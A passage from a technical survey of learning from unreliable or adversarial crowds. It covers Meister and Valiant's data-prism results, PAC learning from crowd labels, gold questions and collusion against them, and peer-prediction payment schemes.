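6. Repeat with the items that are left. Stop when they make up no more than a fraction ε/2 of the total, where ε is the share of errors the manager will accept, and fill them in arbitrarily.

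In the example, the pessimistic guess is no, yes, no, no, no, which is wrong about A and D. If the manager checks A and finds it is yes, the table settles B, C and E correctly, leaving only D. Checking D instead would settle A, B and E. Either way, one trusted rating settles four of the five items.

Each round makes progress. If the guess is good, the manager can accept it for all the remaining items. If it is bad, a random check soon finds an item with its optimistic value, and that item settles at least half of the rest. The implied answers need no checking because they follow from rules that the true answers are known to obey.

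The sample has to be large enough to catch a bad guess. A manager who checked only B and E in the example would find no mismatch and accept two wrong answers. If more than 5% of the guesses are wrong, the chance that 59 random checks all match is less than 5%.

With 10,000 items and an ε of 5%, at most six rounds are needed. Later rounds could require many more trusted ratings, because those ratings cover random items and by the sixth round perhaps only one in 32 falls on an unsettled item. But the same error rate produces fewer errors among 300 items than among 10,000, so Meister and Valiant relax the accuracy required in each round as the number of unsettled items falls. This offsets the ratings that fall on settled items, and each round takes about the same number of trusted ratings. The total is roughly proportional to 1/ε, whereas it would be proportional to 1/ε² if the required accuracy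 were fixed.

Finding an item's optimistic value exactly requires checking its pairs with all the other items, which takes time proportional to n² for a set of n items. A random sample of those pairs is enough to find a value that settles nearly half of the others, and it makes the running time proportional to n.

### From larger sets to smaller ones

When reliable raters are rarer, the manager has to use larger sets of items. Suppose r is 3 and the pattern "yes, yes, no" is forbidden for A, B and C. If A and B are both yes, C must also be yes. Each item besides A and B is likewise determined by one of the four possible patterns for A and B, so at least one of those patterns determines a quarter or more of these items.

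That pattern is the pair's optimistic pattern. The manager assumes it is false and forbids it. After forbidding a pattern for every pair in this way, the manager can use the algorithm above.

The new rules are only assumptions, and some may be false. If a trusted rating shows that A has its optimistic value, the manager has to check a random sample of the answers this implies for other items. If the whole sample is correct, the manager accepts all the implied answers. If the implied answer for B is wrong, A and B together must have the pattern that the manager assumed was impossible. The manager can then use the original rules for sets of three, which are known to be true, to determine the answers for at least a quarter of the other items.

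For larger r, the manager reduces sets of r items to sets of r − 1, then r − 2, and so on down to single items, which gives one pessimistic guess for each item. Each time a check fails, the manager moves back up to a set with one more item. The manager never moves past sets of r − 1 items, because the rules for sets of r items come directly from the ratings. Each round settles at least one in 2^(r−1) of the remaining items. When r is 10, a round may settle only one in 512, so reaching an ε of 5% can take about 1,900 rounds.

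### The number of trusted ratings

Meister and Valiant's algorithm needs a number of trusted ratings roughly proportional to 2^(2r) × log(1/δ)/ε, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. They also give an argument, suggested by an anonymous reviewer, that far fewer are enough in principle:

(r × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The argument concerns the complete answer keys that satisfy every rule. In the five-item example, only four of the 32 possible keys do: the truth, the pessimistic guess and two others. For any set of r items, at least one of the 2^r possible patterns is forbidden, so these keys can't show all of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a collection of keys is the size of the largest set of items on which the collection shows every pattern, so the VC dimension of these keys is less than r.

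Collections with a small VC dimension don't contain many different keys. When r is 2, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits them to n + 1 keys, which is 1,001 for 1,000 items. For any r, a theorem by Haussler shows that a list of at most e(r + 1)(2e/ε)^r keys, where e is about 2.718, contains a close match for every key in the collection, regardless of the number of items. The manager can then use trusted ratings to choose from this list, as with any other list of candidates. The number of trusted ratings needed depends only on the logarithm of the list's length, so it grows roughly in proportion to r rather than exponentially.

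The table compares the two formulas with ε and δ both set to 0.05, natural logarithms, and all constants set to 1.

| Items per rater | Fast algorithm | VC-dimension argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960 | 180 |
| 3 | 3,800 | 240 |
| 10 | 63 million | 660 |

A "constant" number of trusted ratings can therefore be very large. With an r of 10, the fast algorithm would help only a manager with more than 63 million items. That many trusted ratings are needed only when reliable raters are extremely rare, because a manager whose raters judge ten items each can still use smaller sets. If α is 0.2 and reliable raters make no mistakes, sets of three are enough.

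The VC-dimension argument is slow, with a running time that seems to be at least n^r. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a method nearly as fast as theirs could use a number of trusted ratings that grows only moderately with r.

### Why some errors always remain

In one of Meister and Valiant's examples, the true answers are all yes, and for every pair of items the rules forbid answering yes to one and no to the other. Only two answer keys satisfy these rules, all yes and all no. It takes a trusted rating to tell which is correct, and one is enough. Methods based on agreement have the same ambiguity between an answer key and its reverse.

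In the other example, the rules forbid only answering no to every item in a set of r items, so any key with fewer than r noes is allowed. For 1,000 items and an r of 3, there are 500,501 such keys. Answering yes to everything gives at most two wrong answers, but finding them requires checking a large part of the collection. A hundred random trusted ratings would have only a one in ten chance of including a particular item. No method can therefore guarantee a perfect key unless the number of trusted ratings grows in proportion to the number of items.

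This is a serious limitation for a manager looking for something rare. If ten of 10,000 product listings are fraudulent, a key that marks every listing as honest is 99.9% accurate.

### The price in raters

The threshold assumes that there are enough raters to cover every set of r items. A collection of n items has on the order of n^r such sets, so when raters receive random items, Meister and Valiant's result requires about n^r raters. For 1,000 items and an r of 3, that is a billion raters.

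A more careful estimate is higher. There are about 166 million sets of three among 1,000 items. With an α of 0.2 and no mistakes, the correct pattern has a share of 20%, and the manager must be sure that it doesn't fall to 12.5% by chance. With about 1,200 raters per set, the manager could be at least 99% certain that this doesn't happen in any of the sets. That is 200 billion raters, more than twenty times the world's population.

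Fewer raters are needed when each judges more than the minimum number of items, because each then covers many sets at once. *A Data Prism* (2018), the published version of the paper, accounts for this by changing the exponent in the number of raters from r to the smallest set size that meets the threshold. A rater who judges 30 items covers 4,060 sets of three, so by the same estimate 49 million such raters would be enough for 1,000 items. That is still about 1.5 billion ratings, or 1.5 million per item.

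The published version also describes an arrangement that needs far fewer raters, in which the manager decides which items each rater gets. The fast algorithm uses only a small share of the sets, and the number it uses is proportional to n. If the manager collects ratings only for those sets, the number of raters is also nearly proportional to n, multiplied by a factor that depends on α and the accuracy required. That factor is moderate if the manager collects the trusted ratings first. If the raters have to answer first, it can grow exponentially with the number of trusted ratings, because the manager must prepare for every possible outcome of the checks.

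In return, the manager has to assume that the bad raters' answers about one set don't depend on which other sets the manager asks about. Colluders who knew which sets those were could arrange the sampled pairs so that an item seems to settle most of the others when its value is yes, and arrange all its other pairs the opposite way. The manager would then confirm that the item is yes and find that this settles almost nothing. Raters who compare notes on a forum could discover which sets a company is asking about, so the assumption isn't safe against an organised attack.

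### Recovering the views of a small group

The assumption is easier to accept when the "unreliable" raters aren't trying to deceive anyone. In Meister and Valiant's main example, a company has a large survey in which each customer rated a few products. The company later wants to know what full-time students think, but it didn't record who was a student. It can hire some students to rate a limited number of random products and use their answers as the trusted ratings. The students in the survey are the reliable raters, and everyone else's answers may be arbitrary.

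The company then recovers the students' views on nearly all the products, including those that none of the hired students rated. Meister and Valiant call this a "data prism" because it separates one group from a mixture. In the 2017 version, they also suggest a medical use. Researchers could study a few people known to have a certain genetic mutation, then use a large set of patient records to learn about the health of everyone with the mutation, even though the records don't show who has it.

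If 10% of customers are students, and each student gives the group's usual answer 90% of the time, every customer must rate at least four products. If students give it only 70% of the time, the minimum is seven.

The weak point is the requirement that reliable raters' errors be independent. Here an "error" is a student's disagreement with most other students, and real disagreements come in clusters. A student who dislikes one horror film probably dislikes others. The full pattern of usual answers may then be more or less common than the formula predicts, and the smaller group of students with different tastes may largely agree with one another. Meister and Valiant didn't test the method on real survey data.

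### The gap between the two results

The 2016 theorem of Steinhardt and colleagues and Meister and Valiant's result tolerate the same kind of crowd but require very different numbers of ratings per rater. The table assumes that α is 0.2 and that reliable raters are wrong at most 10% of the time. The figure for the 2016 theorem comes from the earlier example, where β and ε are both 0.1 and all constants are 1.

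| | Steinhardt and colleagues | Meister and Valiant, random sets | Meister and Valiant, assigned sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per rater | 12.5 million | 3 | 3 |
| Raters for n items | about n | about n³ | nearly proportional to n |
| Type of rating | scores from 0 to 1 | yes or no | yes or no |
| Bad raters may react to which sets the manager uses | yes | yes | no |

The smallest project that the 2016 theorem covers has 12.5 million items and uses about 1.6 × 10^14 ratings. Meister and Valiant's method, with random sets of three, would need about 2 × 10^21 raters for that many items. The 2016 method is therefore much cheaper in total for large collections, but no project could afford either.

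Meister and Valiant doubt that the matrix methods behind the 2016 result could reach their threshold. Those methods look for a low-rank table, meaning one with few underlying patterns. If each row contains only r ratings, a table of rank r can match all of them exactly, whatever they are. At best, such a table could represent about r different groups of raters, which suggests that the approach fails when α is below 1/r. With ten ratings per rater, that limit is one in ten, compared with one in 1,024 for the method based on patterns.

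Meister and Valiant pose as an open problem whether one method could combine few ratings per rater with a number of raters proportional to n, without assuming anything about how the bad raters react. They offer some partial answers. When r is 2, rules for about n^(3/2) random pairs are enough if the manager follows chains of implications, from A to B and from B to C, instead of single steps. For 1,000 items, that is roughly 32,000 of the 499,500 pairs. For larger r, they think an efficient method is unlikely to work with fewer than about n^(r/2) sets, because nobody had found such a method even for puzzles with random rules.

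Later research has mostly studied those easier puzzles. *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold* (Guruswami, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) shows that about n^(r/2) rules are enough for an efficient algorithm even if an adversary chooses which sets of items have rules. But the content of each rule must come from a random process consistent with the true answers. In a crowd with random assignment, chance picks the sets and the adversaries decide which wrong patterns survive. The key that the algorithm finds also satisfies nearly all the rules but may be far from the truth, as the example with all yes and all no shows.

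*Solving Random Planted CSPs below the $n^{k/2}$ Threshold* (Basu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that needs fewer than n^(r/2) rules but uses more computing time, for puzzles in which both the sets and the rules are random. With 1,000 items and an r of 4, the efficient methods need about a million rules, ignoring constants and logarithms. Basu and colleagues' method can use 100,000, but its running time is n raised to a power proportional to 10. In this case it returns a list of at most 64 keys, one of which is the truth. The paper leaves open whether the same trade-off is possible when an adversary chooses the sets. Neither paper covers rules written by an adversary, so it is still unknown how many raters a hostile crowd requires.

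Regression, a related problem, has a solution between the two extremes. It means predicting a number from d known features, such as a house's price from its size and age. In *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, Das, Jain and colleagues (2022) assume that only a fraction α of the data sources are genuine and that the others may be adversarial. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs about 1/α examples from each source and about d/α² genuine sources. It returns a list of about 1/α² candidate formulas. If α is 0.2, it needs about five examples per source.

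Regression has an advantage over rating separate items because every example from a genuine source gives information about the same d unknown numbers. A reliable rater's answer about one photograph doesn't directly reveal anything about another. Even so, five examples may be too many in practice. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) notes that real sources rarely supply enough data when there are many features, and that the approach of Das and colleagues needs at least about 1/α examples per source. It looks for an efficient method that needs significantly fewer.

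## Training a classifier on labels from a mostly unreliable crowd

The methods so far recover answers for a fixed collection of items, so every new item needs new ratings. A company building a spam filter needs a classifier that can label emails nobody has rated, and it uses the crowd's labels only for training. It doesn't need the right label for every email it has stored, so the manager can choose which items the crowd labels. If raters successfully lie about a few items, they also do little harm, provided that similar items rarely turn up later.

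### PAC learning and the cost of an example

The standard theory is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Items arrive at random from a fixed source, and one unknown rule from a known class labels all of them correctly. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of new items. With correct labels, the number of training examples needed is at most a constant times

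m = (d × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where d is the VC dimension of the class. If d is 10, δ is 5% and the constant is 1, an error of 5% takes about 660 examples and an error of 1% takes about 4,900.

In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) judge a method by the number of crowd labels it uses divided by m. They also measure its load, the most labels any one rater has to give.

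The obvious method, training on the majority vote for each example, needs more raters per example as the dataset grows if every label must be right. When 70% of raters are always right, a standard bound calls for about 140 raters per example to get all 4,900 labels right, and about 210 for a million examples. Accepting a few wrong labels isn't safe, because learning algorithms that expect correct labels can fail badly when the errors are concentrated on certain kinds of items.

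Voting also requires a large majority of reliable raters when those raters are only slightly better than chance. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) finds that if the other raters may be adversarial, the crowd must consist almost entirely of experts to guarantee that votes converge on the truth. For example, if experts are right 51% of the time and everyone else always lies, the average vote is correct only when experts make up more than 98% of the crowd.

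### Labeling and learning at the same time

Awasthi and colleagues lower the cost by using a half-trained classifier to decide where to spend labels. They start with a crowd in which at least 70% of raters are perfect and the rest may answer in any way. Their method uses boosting, a way of combining weak classifiers into a better one. To reach an error of 1%, the manager trains three rules:

1. Train rule 1 on about 660 items with carefully voted labels, so that it is wrong on at most 5% of items.
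2. Collect items that rule 1 gets wrong, mix them with an equal number that it gets right, and train rule 2 on the mixture.
3. Train rule 3 on items where rules 1 and 2 disagree.

The final classifier takes a majority vote of the three rules. If each rule has an error rate of at most p on the kind of items it trained on, the vote has an error rate of at most 3p² − 2p³ on all items, which is about 0.7% when p is 5%.

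Step 2 is difficult because rule 1 is wrong on only one item in 20, and finding those items with careful votes would take as many answers as the obvious method. The manager instead asks raters about each item one at a time, up to a small limit, and drops the item as soon as most of the answers agree with rule 1. If rule 1 was right, this takes 2.5 answers on average. If rule 1 was wrong, the item has at least a 4/7 chance of reaching the limit without being dropped. Only the remaining items get a careful vote.

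When ε is small enough, the cost per example stays constant as the training set grows. Each rater labels a single item, and the manager needs no trusted labels.

### Filtering raters with trusted labels

If perfect raters are a minority, careful votes can be wrong and the filter can discard the wrong items. Awasthi and colleagues therefore remove bad raters until the perfect ones are a large majority.

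If a fraction α of the raters always answer correctly, a wrong answer can get at most 1 − α of the votes. For example, if α is 0.3 and 95% of raters give the same label, that label must be correct. The manager sees only a sample of the votes, so it leaves a margin and accepts a label when more than 1 − α/4 of the sample agree (92.5% in this case). Otherwise the item is contested, and the manager buys a trusted label for it, keeps only the raters who answered correctly, and starts again with the smaller crowd.

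Suppose 300 of 1,000 raters are perfect, and half of the remaining bad raters are wrong on each contested item.

| Trusted labels bought | Perfect raters | Bad raters | α | Largest share agreeing on the next contested item | Share needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 0.30 | 65% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 350 | 0.46 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 300 | 175 | 0.63 | 82% | 84% |
| 3 | 300 | about 88 | 0.77 | | |

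After the third trusted label, α is above 3/4, and the manager can switch to the method for crowds with a large perfect majority.

If enough adversaries lie about an item to make it contested, the manager uses the trusted label to remove all who lied. Otherwise, the accepted label is correct. Adversaries can therefore stay in the crowd only by letting the correct label win.

Trusted labels would remove clever adversaries slowly. The proof guarantees only that each trusted label removes a share α/8 of the crowd, which lowers 1/α by 1/8. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.75 could then take about 16 trusted labels. The paper's introduction gives a limit of 2/α, or six here, which would require each trusted label to remove a share α/2. Both numbers are proportional to 1/α and don't depend on training set size.

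Adversaries could also lie on so few items that the manager never notices. The manager therefore starts by collecting votes on a random sample, just to look for contested items. If 0.25% of all items are contested, a sample of 1,200 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, contested items are probably too rare to push the final error above 1%.

Overall, the method uses a number of crowd labels per example proportional to 1/α, but only when ε is very small. With α at 0.3, d at 10 and all constants set to 1, this term becomes the largest in the formula when ε falls to about 0.02%, which takes 440,000 training examples. The constants also matter. Under the same standard bound, measuring the size of a majority accurately enough takes about 3,800 raters on each of the 1,200 items in the first sample. That is 4.6 million labels before any training, for a classifier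 that would need 4,900 correct labels. A better statistical test would use fewer, but a constant number of labels per example can still be large.

### Reliable raters who make mistakes

The method removes a rater after one mistake on a contested item, so it depends on perfect raters. Someone who is right 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of passing 16 tests. Real raters are often much less accurate. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), 44 crowd workers who sorted music clips by genre had an average accuracy of 73%, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

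Awasthi and colleagues partially address the case of crowds with no perfect raters. If more than half of the raters are wrong on at most a share ε of items, and all the others are wrong on at least 4ε, the manager can identify the good raters by comparing pairs. This works because two good raters disagree on at most 2ε of items, while a good and a bad rater disagree on at least 3ε. The method again requires a majority of good raters. It also doesn't produce a classifier, which would be much harder because the good raters might all share the same mistakes.

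*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) covers the case where reliable raters are a minority and sometimes make mistakes. A reliable rater may be wrong on any given item with probability up to η (Massart noise), and the other raters may be adversarial. The manager accepts the majority vote when its share is at least 1 − (1 − η)α/4. Otherwise, as before, the manager buys a trusted label and removes the raters who got the item wrong.

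Some reliable raters now leave too. Zeng and Shen observe that α still rises if each trusted label removes a larger share of the adversaries than of the reliable raters. Their proof guarantees this when η < α/16. For an α of 0.3, the guarantee requires reliable raters to be wrong less than 1.9% of the time on every item, including the hard ones, and the music workers are wrong far more often than that.

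Adversaries could exploit a higher error rate. Suppose α is 0.3 and η is 10%, so reliable raters who slipped make up 3% of the crowd on a given item. If adversaries amounting to another 4% of the crowd lie, 7% of the crowd is wrong, which is just enough to make the item contested. The manager then buys a trusted label and removes everyone who disagrees with it. That removes a tenth of the reliable raters but only 6% of the adversaries, so α falls to 0.29. The adversaries can repeat this, and the manager keeps paying for trusted labels that make the crowd worse. If many more of them lied, α would still rise, so the condition mainly guards against adversaries who limit how many of them lie on each item.

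Mistakes must also be rare on each individual item. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Screening raters with a trusted label on such a question would remove honest people who share a common misconception.

### Comparing pairs of items

In their second method, Zeng and Shen also ask raters which of two items is more likely to be positive. In their example, deciding whether a patient needs intensive care may take a specialist, but a less experienced doctor may be able to say which of two patients is sicker. The method applies to classifiers that score each item and label it positive if the score is above a threshold.

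The manager uses comparisons to sort the items from least to most likely to be positive, then uses binary search to find where the labels change from negative to positive. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 11,000 comparisons, and the search takes about ten labels instead of 1,000. The crowd votes on each comparison and label under the same acceptance rule, and the manager buys a trusted answer when a vote is contested.

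The manager also uses comparisons to look for the first rule's mistakes. After sorting and labeling a small sample, the manager knows the highest-ranked negative item and the lowest-ranked positive one. Any item that ranks below that negative item must be negative, and any item that ranks above that positive item must be positive.

The table gives the theorems' growth rates, ignoring constants and most logarithms. β is the fraction of raters who are reliable on comparisons, which can differ from α. The rates for Awasthi and colleagues assume a small enough ε. T is the logarithm of (α − αη)/(α − η) to the base 1/(1 − η), and T′ is the same expression with β in place of α. If α is 0.3, T is about 2.4 for any permitted η.

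| Method | Reliable raters' error rate | Crowd labels | Crowd comparisons | Trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, α at least 0.7 | 0 | d/ε | none | none |
| Awasthi and colleagues, any α | 0 | d/(αε) | none | 1/α |
| Zeng and Shen, labels only | below α/16 | T × d/(α²ε) | none | T |
| Zeng and Shen, with comparisons | below α/16 and β/16 | (T + T′) × log(d/ε)/α² | (T + T′) × d/(β²ε) | T + T′ |

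The constants are again large. With α = 0.3 and η = 1%, applying the guaranteed improvement step by step gives about 20 trusted labels for the labels-only method.

Comparisons reduce the number of labels needed but not the total number of questions. Zeng and Shen cite a proof that this total can't fall below a constant times d + 1/ε in general. They note that platforms often pay the same for a comparison as for a label, in which case sorting 1,000 items costs about 11 times as much as voting on each one. Comparisons are worth using if cheaper raters can answer them, or if people answer them so much more accurately that β is well above α.

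### What the filter takes for granted

All these theorems assume that one rule in the class is right about every item. For matters of taste there may be no such rule, and a manager who checks raters against a trusted label would remove everyone who disagrees with the manager. Some questions also have several right answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies learners who see either all the correct labels for an item or just one. A manager with a single trusted label per item would wrongly remove raters who gave a different correct answer. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) measures how much raters disagree instead of assuming a hidden true label. But it assumes raters answer independently, so its guarantees don't cover colluders.

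The manager must also be able to ask the same rater several questions. Every new rater has to answer all the earlier test items before giving a useful label, so one label could require 16 tests. The manager can't skip the tests when α is one half or less, because a method that gets only one answer from each rater needs a reliable majority.

The proof by Awasthi and colleagues treats each rater as a fixed list of answers, so a rater who failed a test would fail it again. But real people can learn the answer and return under a new name. Suppose all the removed raters in the example above return and pass the three tests. The manager then believes that α is 0.77 and accepts simple majorities, but 70% of the crowd is still bad and can outvote the others on all other questions. Colluders who share the test questions could do the same without being removed. The manager could keep checking with fresh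 trusted labels, but the number needed would have no fixed limit.

### Learning from many untrusted sources

If raters make only random errors, each at their own rate, the manager can use fewer labels without removing adversaries. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) combines majority votes, a trial-and-error search for the best option, and a learning algorithm that tolerates random noise.

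In other research, the sources supply their own items as well as labels, as when hospitals pool patient records. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can get as close as desired to the best possible classifier if fewer than half of the sources are corrupted and each source supplies enough examples. The learner must keep the sources separate. If an adversary corrupts each example in a single dataset with probability 20%, an older result implies that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 25%, however large the dataset is.

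In their setting, adding more sources may not help, because part of their error bound is proportional to the error one source would produce by learning alone, and only more examples per source can reduce that part. Awasthi and colleagues need just one label per rater when perfect raters are a large majority, because their manager chooses the items and can ask many raters about the same item. Adversaries can then corrupt the labels but not the items.

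Differences between honest sources make learning harder. In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (2018), users share one true rule but see different kinds of items, and some users are adversarial. According to Konstantinov and colleagues' summary, a learner can find a good classifier for each honest user, but no single classifier that is reliably good for all of them. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) study k sources with noisy labels and no adversaries. They show that learning from the sources together takes a number of examples proportional to k/ε², while a single source needs a number proportional to 1/ε. For ten sources and an ε of 1%, these are 100,000 and 100, ignoring constants. Avoiding the slower rate requires learning each source separately, which gives up the benefit of sharing data.

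More data from each source also helps in other problems. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) studies how to estimate the frequency of each of several answers when a share η of people submit corrupted batches of m answers. Its target error is at least η√(log(1/η)/m). When η is 10%, this lower limit is 15% with one answer per person and 2.8% with 30.

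For regression with mostly adversarial sources, *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* reduces the number of examples needed per source from roughly 1/α, as in Das and colleagues' work, to any chosen small power of 1/α, where α is the fraction of sources that are genuine. It returns a list of about 1/α formulas, but needs many more sources and stronger assumptions about the data. The improvement matters only when genuine sources are extremely rare. With all constants set to 1, its sample-size formula gives fewer than 1/α examples per source only if less than about one source in 5,000 is genuine. When α is 0.2, it gives more than 170, compared with five for 1/α.

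Labels can be checked even when no rater is honest. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes a setup in which an untrusted party labels the data and a verifier uses a few trusted labels to catch any labeling that isn't almost correct. For example, if the verifier secretly knows the answers to 300 random items, a labeler who is wrong on 1% of all items will get at least one of those 300 wrong 95% of the time. The verifier can then reject the labels, but still needs honest ones to train a classifier.

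## Other ways to decide which raters to trust

The filter in the previous section gets trusted labels one at a time, when the crowd disagrees. Managers more often prepare test questions in advance, pay raters for matching each other, or let raters gain influence over time.

| Approach | What it needs besides ordinary ratings | When most raters are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Items with known answers, hidden among the others | Works while raters can't tell which items are gold |
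| Checking random items afterwards | Trusted ratings | Works |
| Paying raters who agree | Nothing | Fails, because lying can pay better than honesty |
| The "surprisingly popular" answer | Each rater's guess about the other raters' answers | Fails, but can correct an honest majority that is mistaken |
| Reputation | Someone who later finds out whether the ratings were right | Works, but every dishonest account adds a cost |

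### Gold questions and entrance tests

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the usual practice of hiding gold questions, whose answers the manager already knows, among ordinary ones so that raters can't give them special care. In an entrance test, raters answer gold questions before they start the job. The survey recommends making the test hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions.

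Suppose α is 0.2, reliable raters are right 90% of the time, and everyone else tosses a coin. The manager gives each rater ten yes/no gold questions and keeps those who get at least seven right. The labeling platform CrowdFlower applied the same 70% pass mark to the raters in *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions. About 99% of the reliable raters pass and 17% of the coin-tossers do, which raises α to 0.59. With 30 gold questions and the same pass mark, only 2% of the coin-tossers pass and α rises to 0.92. The test works even when reliable raters start as a minority, because it doesn't compare raters with each other. But it can reject many honest raters with modest skill. Someone who is right 60% of the time passes the ten-question version only 38% of the time.

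A few good raters can produce better answers than many doubtful ones. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who were right only 53% of the time on average and gave them ten gold questions each. A method that used those questions to pick fewer than ten workers produced better answers than one that hired as many as the budget allowed.

#### How many gold questions to use

Every gold question a rater answers takes the place of an ordinary one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for raters who estimate numbers, such as prices. In their simplest model, each rater's guesses are too high or too low by a fixed amount, plus random noise. The manager measures a rater's average error on k gold questions and subtracts it from the rater's other answers. If r raters answer each ordinary item and the noise has variance σ², the average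 squared error is

(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k).

More gold questions make the second factor smaller, but they also reduce r. When each rater answers ℓ questions in total, the best number of gold questions, k, is about √ℓ. For 100 questions, the exact formula gives nine. Using one or fifty instead would make the squared error about two-thirds larger. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to about 15.

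The manager can use fewer gold questions by also learning about raters from their agreement on ordinary items. With 1,000 items and 1,000 raters who each answer 100 questions, three gold questions are then enough. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler warn that this method may do badly if the model is wrong, and a colluding majority would make it very wrong. Their models include no adversaries, so even the √ℓ rule applies only to raters who make honest mistakes.

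#### Recognising the gold

Managers usually reuse gold questions because known answers are expensive, but reuse helps colluding raters identify them. Suppose the earlier crowd of 1,000 raters, who each score 30 of 10,000 items, also answer ten questions each from a pool of 100 gold ones. Each gold question goes to 100 raters and each ordinary item to three. If 20 colluders compare their lists, they should find about 77 items that at least two of them received, of which about 61 will be gold.

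In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini use data from a real platform to show that colluding workers can detect which questions are likely to be gold, answer those correctly, and lie on the rest. Eickhoff and co-authors found in simulations that, even without this kind of attack, gold questions protected less against spam than people commonly assume.

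Rating random items after the crowd has finished, as recommended earlier, means there are no special questions for raters to recognise. Ten random checks have a 65% chance of catching a rater who lied on a tenth of the items. In *VQA Therapy* (2023), researchers checked ten random pieces of finished work from each of 20 crowdworkers and gave feedback. Twelve workers passed the first check without any issues, 18 passed the second, and all 20 passed the third.

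Checking every rater this way takes too many trusted ratings when the crowd is large. Ten checks for each of 1,000 raters would take 10,000, as many as rating the whole collection. Gold questions need far fewer because the same hundred answers test everybody, but that reuse also lets colluders find them. The 2016 method of Steinhardt and colleagues avoids testing individual raters by using the manager's ratings to choose among lists of favourites.

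#### Paying for correct gold answers

A manager can also use gold questions to set pay. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a rule that multiplies pay for each correct gold answer and reduces it for each gold question skipped, so that raters answer only when confident enough. *Double or Nothing* (2014) assumes that raters want to maximise their expected pay. This assumption is reasonable for a spammer, but a company that wants its own product at the top of a ranking won't care about losing a few cents per rating.

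Raters who do care about pay will work only as hard as they need to. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a bonus for raters who do well enough on n gold questions. More gold questions make the test more precise, so a rater can safely aim closer to the pass mark. As a result, the variance of the pass/fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and going from 100 gold questions to 400 reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of awarding the bonus wrongly would shrink exponentially as n increased.

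#### Open-ended tasks

A multiple-choice question has a short list of possible answers, and the manager can mark one as correct. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) gives the example of finding a chief executive's mobile number, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Essays and advice are even harder to mark because many different answers may be good. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that research on gold has mostly considered multiple-choice questions, and that people often turn to crowds when true answers are hard to obtain.

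Gold questions are hard to find for comparisons between two chatbot answers, which often have no clearly correct result. Liu, Cai and colleagues offer a partial solution. They argue that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary ones, so they choose the pairs about which a reward model is most confident. In a test on 90 Prolific annotators, these pairs separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

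These are the easiest comparisons, so a rater who judges easy pairs honestly and lies about close ones, like the "crafty" adversary of Kurve and colleagues, would pass. Checking finished work suits open-ended tasks better, because the manager only has to judge the answer a rater gave. The manager must still be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Paying raters for agreement

If the manager has no known answers to check raters against, they can pay raters for matching each other, which economists call peer prediction. *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?* tested a payment based on how similar workers' answers were in one of its MTurk studies.

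The simplest scheme pays a rater $1 for matching the answer of another randomly chosen rater of the same item. Suppose half of the items are truly "yes" and all raters are right 90% of the time. If the others are honest, an honest answer earns 82 cents on average and the opposite answer earns 18 cents.

The scheme fails when one answer is rare. If 5% of product listings are fraudulent, most listings that look fraudulent to a rater are false alarms. Another rater will call such a listing fraudulent only 36% of the time, so it pays better to call it genuine. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The manager uses each rater's report to predict what another rater will say, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is. In this example, a report of fraud raises the predicted chance that the other rater reports fraud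 from 14% to 36%, and a report that the listing is genuine lowers it to 10%. If the payment is $1 minus the squared error of the prediction, a rater who thinks a listing looks fraudulent expects 77 cents for saying so and 71 cents for calling it genuine.

This method requires the manager to know how common fraud is and how accurate the raters are. It also doesn't stop everyone from calling every listing genuine, which earns 99 cents each, compared with an average of 89 cents for honest work.

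*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a payment scheme for yes/no questions that doesn't reward raters for giving the same answer every time. It pays two raters for agreeing on an item they share, then subtracts the same amount if their answers to two different items match. Raters who always say yes match on everything and earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two answers. Both papers prove that no strategy pays better than honesty if raters know nothing about an item except what they learn by judging it.

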